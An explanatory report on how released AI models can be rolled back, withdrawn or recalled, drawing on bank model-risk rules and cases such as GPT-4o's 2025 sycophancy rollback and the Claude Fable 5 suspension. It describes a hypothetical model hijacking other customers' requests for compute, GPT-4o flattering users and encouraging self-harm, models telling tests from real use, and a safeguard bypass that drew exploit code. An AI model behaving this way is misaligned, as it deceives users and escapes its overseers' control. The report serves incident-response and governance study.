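# Rolling back released AI models, and what a safety review finished after release is worth

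## What can be undone once an AI model has been released?

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the developer some way to use it. What the developer can later undo depends mostly on whether it also released the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. The values of the weights are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, while people without the weights have to go through someone who has them.

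A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, stays on the servers of its developer or a partner cloud company. Users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers withhold the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

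Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with several arrangements in between. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with a separate step for hosted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behavior by training it further on a small set of examples.

| Release mode | What outsiders get | What the developer can still take back |
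|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Selected people use the model on the developer's servers | Each tester's access |
| Public app or monitored API | Anyone who signs up can send requests | Any user's access, any feature, or the whole model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train their own version, which stays on the developer's servers | The same, including the customers' versions |
| Gated download | Approved applicants receive the weights | Only future downloads |
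| Open download | Everyone can have the weights | Only the developer's own upload |

Shevlane calls the hosted part of this scale structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer offers the model through an interface it controls, and can therefore enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. Even this control is never complete, because customers can use hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

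Solaiman calls gated download an unreliable technical barrier because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

People who have a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 upfront. But a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Hardware costs therefore slow the spread of the largest models, but they don't remove the copies people already have.

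### What a pre-release review covers, and why some releases come first

Validation is the independent review meant to establish, before release, that a model is safe enough for its intended use. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, for example. Safeguard tests measure how well its refusals and filters hold up when a user tries to get round them. In red-teaming, people play the attacker, and those from outside the company have less reason to hold back. The results can change a release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

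What reviewers should test depends on how the model is released. A hosted model reaches users with filters and monitoring in place, and the developer can test it with or without them. OpenAI ran the evaluations in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card without the outer safeguards, to see how the underlying model behaves, and planned to keep monitoring and adjusting safeguards after launch. Outer safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public, because users can leave them out. Reviewers of an open-weight model therefore have to consider what a hostile and competent person could turn it into. Tse and colleagues want reviewers to fine-tune the model for harm themselves before release, with full access to its weights and internal states. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists tests that include deliberate retraining for harm.

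*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers should respond to incidents, gives several reasons why even a finished review misses things. Testers cannot try every use of a general-purpose model. Some dangers arise only when the model interacts with other systems or a determined attacker. A model can also become more capable after release, as people connect it to tools or find better ways of prompting it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed.

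A late review is a safety review finished after the model's release. Outsiders can't easily tell it from a late report on a review that was finished on time. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card (a developer's description of a model and its tests), the company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". After the card appeared, Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that its lateness and gaps suggested unfinished testing. He said it was also possible that Google had finished testing and was holding the results until the model reached all users. In either case the public lacks the results at release, but if the review itself is late, the developer lacks them too.

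Other releases came with even less public evidence about safety. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking, but only Thinking had a system card. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong post about Pro, says that to its authors' knowledge nobody had run safety evaluations on the model. OpenAI may have run tests that it never published.

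Bankston blamed a race to market, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the same pressure, in which a company that holds a model back for safety may fall behind one that does not. Little prevents an early release, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found, the industry has no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights, and safety practices differ widely between companies. A developer that hosts its model can also argue, more convincingly, that real use exposes flaws no test would have found and that it can fix them on its own servers. The strength of that argument depends on what the developer can undo.

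### Rollback, withdrawal and recall

Rollback means replacing a released model or safeguard with an earlier version. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw. Withdrawal means ending the supply of a model, without reaching copies that users already hold. Recall means getting those copies back or disabling them. (Banks have a formal process of their own for taking a model out of use, called decommissioning.)

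EU law makes nearly the same distinction. The AI Act defines withdrawal as measures to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as measures aimed at the return to the provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use", of a system that deployers already have (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under the Act, the Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*).

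Users of a hosted model never hold a copy, so a developer can end the supply and disable the product in one step by switching off its servers and having its cloud partners do the same. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it within minutes by deleting its upload, but it cannot disable the copies on other people's computers, and a legal request to recall the model does not give it that ability.

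### Access, copies and consequences

"Can the release be undone?" runs together three questions, and the answers can differ for the same model on the same day.

Access is the easiest part of a release to reverse. A host can block a user, a region or everyone. Access to open weights is partly reversible, because platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but it does not stop a motivated person who finds the files elsewhere.

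Copying is harder to undo, because each download can become the source of further downloads and of derivatives, modified versions that may have another name and lack the original safeguards. A hosted model normally leaves no copies with its users, but it may leave some with business partners, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners that have access to the weights. Thieves could also copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they judge that current security may not withstand the most capable attackers.

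Hosting a model gives much less of an advantage in undoing the consequences of its use, because these lie outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that relaxes a request limit on its hosted model, which then powers a network of AI agents that steals trade secrets from chip makers. Restoring the limit slows the agents but doesn't recover the secrets. Fraud, a published deepfake or a weapon design already saved to disk would also outlast the correction as residual harm. A company can therefore withdraw access to a hosted model and, barring theft or careless partners, all copies of it, but the consequences may be as permanent as those of any other release.

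A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but nobody can reverse an open release. Tse and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of risk management for open weights, and their view has some credibility because Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models. Permanence can also benefit users. Solaiman and colleagues note that someone who runs a model locally keeps access to the same version for as long as they like. No developer can take it away or quietly change it. Whether permanence is a danger or a benefit depends on the model.

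### From the flaw to the fix

Every correction, whatever the release mode, has to pass through the same chain. Someone finds the flaw, someone with authority decides to act, engineers carry out the change, and someone checks whether it has reached the people and machines it was meant for. If a flaw is present from the day of release, the time for which it stays open is the sum of the delays:

*total exposure = time to find + time to decide + time to act + time to confirm and complete the fix's reach*

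In a hypothetical case, a late review finds a dangerous flaw 30 days after release, managers take three days to decide what to do, and engineers take one day to patch the flaw and another to confirm that the patch works everywhere. Users are exposed to the flaw for 35 days, mostly before the review finds it. Finishing the review two weeks sooner would save 14 days, while doubling the engineers' speed would save only one. Days are a crude measure, since the harm also depends on how many people exploit the flaw each day.

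O'Brien and colleagues use a model borrowed from cybersecurity to divide incident response into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Preparation is done before an incident so that the later stages take less time.

The late review, the developer's own logs, outside researchers or a newspaper may reveal the flaw. Logs help only if someone can interpret them, and O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to struggle with too much data, the balance between false alarms and missed problems, and skilled attackers who evade monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies, but it can look for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models.

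Deciding to restrict a released model can take longer than fixing it, because the company risks its reputation, its revenue and possibly a lawsuit, and services that customers have built on the model may stop working. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) therefore recommends that developers set the thresholds for action in advance. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend writing the right to restrict access into customer contracts and preparing fallback systems for those who depend on the model, so that managers don't have to negotiate these things during an incident.

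A host's clearest advantage is in carrying out the change, because a fix on the server applies to everyone who uses the model. The host's options, which O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections, range from blocking one user to shutting the model down. The developer of an open-weight model can publish repaired weights and ask people to switch, but people who downloaded the model to misuse it have good reason to keep the old version.

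Checking the result also depends on whether the model is hosted or its weights are open. A host can repeat the failed test on the live model and watch the traffic. With open weights, there is no central place to count the copies still running. Even public copies are hard to police, because platforms that distribute large numbers of models can struggle to identify and remove those that break their rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). For open weights, the time needed for this check, the last term in the sum, therefore has no upper limit, however quickly the developer completed the other three steps.

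## How do banks withdraw a model, and what does withdrawal leave in place?

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price trades and to estimate how much money they might lose. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banking is a helpful comparison for AI because a bank can take a model out of use almost completely, but it usually can't undo the loans and trades it made while it relied on the model.

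A typical bank model does one narrow job. A credit-scoring model, for example, uses an applicant's income and payment history to estimate the chance that they won't repay. Employees or other software then act on the estimate, and most of the harm from a bad model comes from those actions.

### How a bank retires a model

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists the steps for taking a model out of use in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline defines decommissioning as the "formal retirement of a model from active use". A bank might retire a model after a severe failure, after monitoring has repeatedly found errors beyond the agreed limits, or because staff override its results too often. It might also retire a model that is out of date or costs more than it is worth.

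OSFI expects the bank to alert everyone with a stake in the model, which can include its developers, reviewers and users as well as lawyers and compliance staff. The bank finds them through its model inventory, a central record of every model that carries more than negligible risk. Each entry lists the model's version, owner, approver, approved uses, data sources, known limitations, dependencies and the date it went live. A lender about to retire its credit-scoring model might discover from the inventory that another department uses the same scores to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans, and so needs a replacement too.

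The bank also keeps the retired model and its documentation for a set period. Staff can run the old model on the same data as its successor and investigate large differences, or return it to service if the successor fails. OSFI lets the bank decide how long this period lasts and how long decommissioned models stay in the inventory. The retained copy is normally harmless because it sits on the bank's own computers and nobody acts on its results.

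Withdrawing a model from an outside supplier takes extra steps, which OSFI tells banks to work out case by case. The bank may never have had the supplier's code or data. It can stop using the model, but the supplier can keep selling it to other banks, each of which has to discover the flaw and decide for itself whether to withdraw the model.

Finally, and most ambitiously, OSFI wants the bank to monitor downstream effects "to ensure no residual impacts". Retiring a credit-scoring model that approved too many risky borrowers prevents more bad approvals, but the existing loans stay on the bank's books for years. Applicants whom the model wrongly rejected may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, or given up on buying a house. Monitoring can detect some of these effects but can't reverse them.

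Instead of retiring a model, banks often choose a milder step. They can recalibrate it, restrict it to certain uses or correct its output by hand, for instance by adding 10% to every loss estimate until engineers have fixed the underlying problem. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls these manual corrections post-model adjustments. In *PS6/23* (2023), its response to an industry consultation, the PRA accepted that they are an important tool for managing risk.

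The same consultation led the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to give banks more freedom over exceptions to their own rules. Banks had objected that a draft principle was too prescriptive and that restricting a model's use isn't always appropriate. The PRA removed three clauses on how banks should escalate exceptions and let them decide the process. The final principles, published in the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. They cover how banks identify, govern, develop and validate models and mitigate their risks, and they also apply to models from suppliers. The PRA had updated *SS1/23* by August 2026.

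### What US supervisors expect before and after validation

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies write that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but they accept that an urgent business need, among other circumstances, may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they say, sound practice is to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, to tell the relevant people about those limitations, and to choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring its performance more closely.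 The agencies set no deadline for finishing the validation. If it goes badly, their only guidance is the general advice to consider corrective action.

The Federal Reserve and OCC were firmer in their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They told banks that couldn't validate a model before use to document that fact, report it to users and senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. If validation later found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until it had resolved them. The 2011 guidance thus set a default consequence for a late review, while the 2026 text leaves the consequence to the bank.

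The new guidance also has no procedure for retiring a model. When a model no longer performs as expected, the agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, or correcting its output. They describe the inventory as a common industry practice that covers models "under development or in use". The inventory in the 2011 guidance also included recently retired models, as OSFI's still does. A large US bank will probably keep recording the models it retires, since it needs to know which old model it could go back to, but its supervisors no longer ask for this in their guidance.

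None of this is binding in itself. The agencies state they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, resulting from poor management of model risk. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. A bank has to choose controls for the excluded systems under its general risk management, and the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. In the meantime, SR 26-2 sets no conditions for a US bank that puts a chatbot into service before anyone has validated it. OSFI, by contrast, includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model, and tells banks to prepare for systems that make decisions or change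 their own parameters.

### Why a bank is able to withdraw a model

A bank can withdraw a model mainly because one institution runs it. Its users work for the bank or a subsidiary it controls, and have no reason to hide a copy from the head office. Managers can instruct every user to stop. This is harder in large groups, where a foreign branch may be using a model that the parent company built. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects British banks to apply its principles to their overseas subsidiaries and branches as well.

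Managers can use the inventory to work out where to look, and a fallback lets them act without halting the business. OSFI wants banks to prepare contingency plans for a model that becomes unavailable, deteriorates or fails. For credit scoring, the plan might be to return to the previous model, or to have loan officers decide by hand for a few weeks. Without such a plan, managers may keep a bad model running because switching it off would disrupt the business.

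Limits on use cap the damage while the review is still under way. Suppose a bank lets an unvalidated model approve at most $20 million of loans a month, and the validation takes three months. The most that can depend on the model by then is:

*maximum exposure = monthly limit × months until withdrawal = $20 million × 3 = $60 million*

If the validation shows that the default rate on this lending will be two percentage points higher than the model predicted, the bank has about $1.2 million of unexpected defaults, before it recovers anything from the borrowers. It can decide in advance whether using the model three months early is worth that risk. Doubling either the limit or the validation time would double the possible damage.

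Banks also have a financial reason to withdraw a bad model. The Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and the bank bears much of that loss. But the department that uses a model may earn bonuses from the business it brings in. The US agencies therefore want reviewers to have enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. A bank that has an inventory, a fallback and limits may still fail to use them.

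OSFI's approval rule leaves room for such a failure. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating measures in place, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. Justification alone can be enough, so a bank might approve a model on the promise of later repairs and then forget to make them.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank tracked the office's risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. For example, if a one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million and the model is right, the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty.

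The office was over its VaR limit in January 2012, when the bank's model reviewers approved a new model for calculating VaR. According to the report that JPMorgan's own task force published in January 2013, the reviewers knew that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets and that this invited errors. They approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the process, but nobody checked whether it did.

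One step in the spreadsheets mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, instead of by their average as the modeler had intended. The sum is twice the average, so each change came out at half its proper size and the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. When the new model took effect, the office's reported VaR fell by about half, which brought it back under the limit even though the traders had not reduced their positions.

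In May the bank withdrew the new model and returned to the previous one. It had reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office, which rose to $129 million when recalculated with the old model. The rollback worked because the bank still had the earlier model, which lacked the flaw.

The losses continued. On May 10, JPMorgan disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The bank spent the next few months trying to reduce the portfolio's risk, and by the end of the year its losses had passed $6 billion, according to an official summary quoted in beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*. Roughly $4 billion of that came after the disclosure. Restoring the old model gave managers a better estimate of the risk, but they still had to get rid of the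 positions they had built up under the wrong one.

The model wasn't responsible for the whole $6 billion. It didn't place any trades, and managers might not have shrunk the portfolio even if they had seen a correct figure in February. But it gave them one less reason to ask questions. The VaR limit was supposed to restrain the office, but the bank measured compliance using the same model, even though work attached to the model's approval was unfinished. The limit therefore couldn't protect the bank from errors in the model.

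### Knight Capital's order router, 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, made its losses worse in August 2012 by going back to its old software. Knight was not a bank, and the software that failed was an ordinary program for sending orders, not a statistical model. But it should have been easy to withdraw, because Knight owned it and ran it on eight of its own servers.

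As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes, Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones for different trading venues. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after filling the customer's order.

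In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's engineers planned to delete Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched it on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. The exchange's program didn't start until August 1, so the gradual installation gave Knight no chance to see how the servers handled the orders the code was written for.

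Knight had one warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag activated Power Peg. Knight's engineers could see that something was wrong but not where. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, rolling them back to a version that contained the flaw. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

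In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold a further $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had some of the controls that should contain such a failure, but it hadn't connected them. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, which no automated system enforced across the firm. The main tool for watching risk depended on a person to notice a problem, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely, and no instructions for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. According to the SEC, a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have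 prevented the whole event. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.)

In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, and disconnecting the router could not change the prices of trades already made.

Knight's experience complicates OSFI's advice to keep a retired model as a fallback. The old code was dangerous because live software could still call it, and because Knight had changed the system around it without retesting the old code. A bank that keeps an old model should store it where nothing can start it by accident and test it before relying on it. In an emergency, it may be safer to stop the system than to go back to an earlier version that nobody has tried for years.

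### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

A hosted AI model meets most of the conditions that let a bank withdraw its own models, but an open-weight model stops meeting them once people have downloaded it.

| What makes withdrawal feasible for a bank | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One institution runs the model | The developer does, sometimes with cloud partners | Anyone with a copy can run it |
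| An inventory shows where the model is in use | The developer knows its direct customers, but not everything they build | Nobody has a complete list |
| A fallback is ready | Often an earlier version, if the developer keeps it working | The developer can publish one, but users decide whether to switch |
| Limits cap exposure during the review | The developer can restrict users, requests and features | The developer can't limit copies that people already have |

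The comparison between a bank and a host is closest for switching a model off and weaker for limiting its use. A bank can cap an unvalidated credit model at $60 million of loans and know roughly what it stands to lose, because the limit and the loss are both in dollars. An AI developer can cap the number of requests, but a million requests might do no harm while a single one might help somebody plan an attack. Limits still reduce exposure to common, modest harms such as bad advice, where the damage grows roughly with use.

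The host also has less reason than a bank to act early. A bank loses money on its own loans when a credit model fails, but when a hosted AI model helps a fraudster, the victim bears most of the loss, and the developer suffers only if it loses customers, gets sued or faces a regulator. Setting thresholds for action in advance is therefore at least as important for AI developers as for banks, and so is JPMorgan's lesson about measurement. If a developer relies on a new model to monitor how that same model is used, a flaw in the model may also hide the evidence that it should be withdrawn.

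A bank that has downloaded an open-weight model such as Llama 4 onto its own servers can still list it in its inventory, limit what employees do with it, keep another model ready and retire its copy by following OSFI's steps. Retiring that copy does not remove the copies that others have downloaded.

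## How far can a hosted model be corrected or withdrawn?

A developer that hosts its own model can change what the model does, for whom and how often, without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues sort these deployment corrections into five groups.

| Correction | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account or a group, or admit only people on an approved list | A blocked person can open another account |
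| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour, the number of users, or the number of apps built on the model | One answer may be enough to do harm |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in, retrain it to refuse | Filters make mistakes, and refusals can fail |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes uses, cut the model off from the web and other tools | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
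| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it | Legitimate users lose the model too |

Developers can combine these corrections. They might let outside auditors keep fine-tuning a model while removing that feature for everyone else, or draw up a list of essential customers, such as emergency services, who keep access when others lose it. However, attackers could break into the accounts on such a list. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a company considers keeping its approved customers online but shuts the model down for everyone because of this risk.

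Limits on users and uses also depend on knowing who the users are, and a developer may not know who uses a customer's app. Retraining has a different weakness. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding the answers people prefer, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

Shutdowns also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A developer can easily bring back a model it has taken off the market, but not one it has deleted. It can also promise to keep the model offline until an independent reviewer approves its return. A review finished after the first release can then still determine whether the model is released again.

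Some corrections take only days. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, some of its safeguards were invisible, so users couldn't tell when one had affected an answer. By June 11 the company had apologized and said it would make them visible that week, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them, and that it had wanted to release the model quickly. It could release the quicker version partly because it could replace that version later.

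### The four phases of a correction

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their four phases of incident response with an invented case. A week ago, a company began offering a model with internet access. One user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the copy of the model working on this task hacks into the stream of other customers' requests and replaces some of them with pieces of its own work. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the model's answers have nothing to do with what customers asked.

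How well the company responds that night depends on its preparation. It has already set the system to cut off everyone except essential customers automatically if users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. It has also put in writing who may shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop it. At 5 a.m., with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team consults the plan and orders a full shutdown.

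Monitoring trips the threshold, but it can easily lag, as the example shows. People see only about a tenth of the bad answers, since software consumes the rest. When 15% of all answers are bad, complaints therefore cover only 1.5% of the total, even if everyone who sees a bad answer complains. Complaints reach 3% an hour later, when 30% of answers are bad. A lower threshold would trigger action sooner but would also cut customers off unnecessarily more often. Developers can supplement complaints by retesting the live model and scanning requests and answers for signs of danger. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms and from harmless causes, such as a security test that the company approved.

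In the execution stage, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. If a user gets help designing a dangerous pathogen, closing the account contains the incident unless the user has already passed the design on. Either way, the developer must still fix the flaw so that the next user can't get the same help. Containment can take minutes, while remediation may require retraining and then new tests to check that the repair works and hasn't broken something else.

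In the follow-up, the security team discovers that the model itself caused the attack. The company keeps it offline and refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with outsiders involved in the testing. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that promise customers a minimum uptime, because a company might otherwise restore a dangerous model early to avoid paying compensation.

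Real companies would have stronger reasons to hesitate than the one in the example. O'Brien and colleagues list the loss of money, reputation and customers, and the fear that an open-weight model will soon offer the same dangerous ability anyway. They also warn that a developer under competitive pressure may play down the dangers before release because it expects to fix them afterwards, and so rely too much on corrections that should be the last line of defense.

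### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI carried out the best-known rollback of a hosted model in April 2025. On April 24, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the release the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Outside testing after the release also found that the model encouraged self-harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

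OpenAI described what went wrong in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29 and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed this signal had weakened another that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had reviewed the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good test and trial results. The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' immediate approval and then judged it partly by whether users approved. JPMorgan's risk limit failed in 2012 for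 a similar reason.

Users noticed over the weekend and posted examples online. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. This contained much of the problem within hours. On Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. About five days passed between the start of the launch and the end of the rollback, and roughly three of them were spent finding the flaw and deciding to act.

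Users discovered the flaw quickly, largely because anyone who asked ChatGPT about a bad business idea could see the flattery. A model that had become better at helping someone make a weapon would not have drawn such a wave of complaints, since the few people who noticed would have had reason to keep quiet. Developers can't rely on users to find dangers of that kind when their own tests don't cover them. A rollback also only returns a fault to its previous level, so the older GPT-4o was less sycophantic but not necessarily free of the tendency.

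### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organizations for defensive use. Fable 5, the public version, shares the same underlying model but came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that seem to seek help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic finished its review of Fable 5 before releasing it. In the weeks before the launch, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The events that followed are therefore a test of withdrawal, and provide little evidence about how a late review would have turned out.

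Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary.

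Accounts of the following day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday in which the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

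The directive called for a limit on users, the first of the five corrections. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. To apply the narrower correction, it would have needed to verify every user's citizenship in advance, which would have considerably reduced privacy and convenience.

#### Why the two sides disagreed

Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and use the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called dangerous. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort, according to a Politico account relayed by Fortune (2026).

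The bypass may not have been their only concern. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears about who had had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk, and withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing important away from attackers.

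Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported this view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and she couldn't consider any intelligence the government had withheld. Anthropic's own account also became a little less reassuring. On June 12 it mentioned only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but on June 30 it also mentioned the exploit code.

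The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify action. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability and range of attacks. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. A shared scale wouldn't have removed the disagreement, but both sides could have argued about something more specific than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

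#### The return and its price

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had contained the problem in an evening but took more than two weeks to remedy it to the government's satisfaction. Engineering accounted for only part of that time. Talks were also under way in Washington, and Herrera and Nolan reported that the first round had ended without a deal by June 16.

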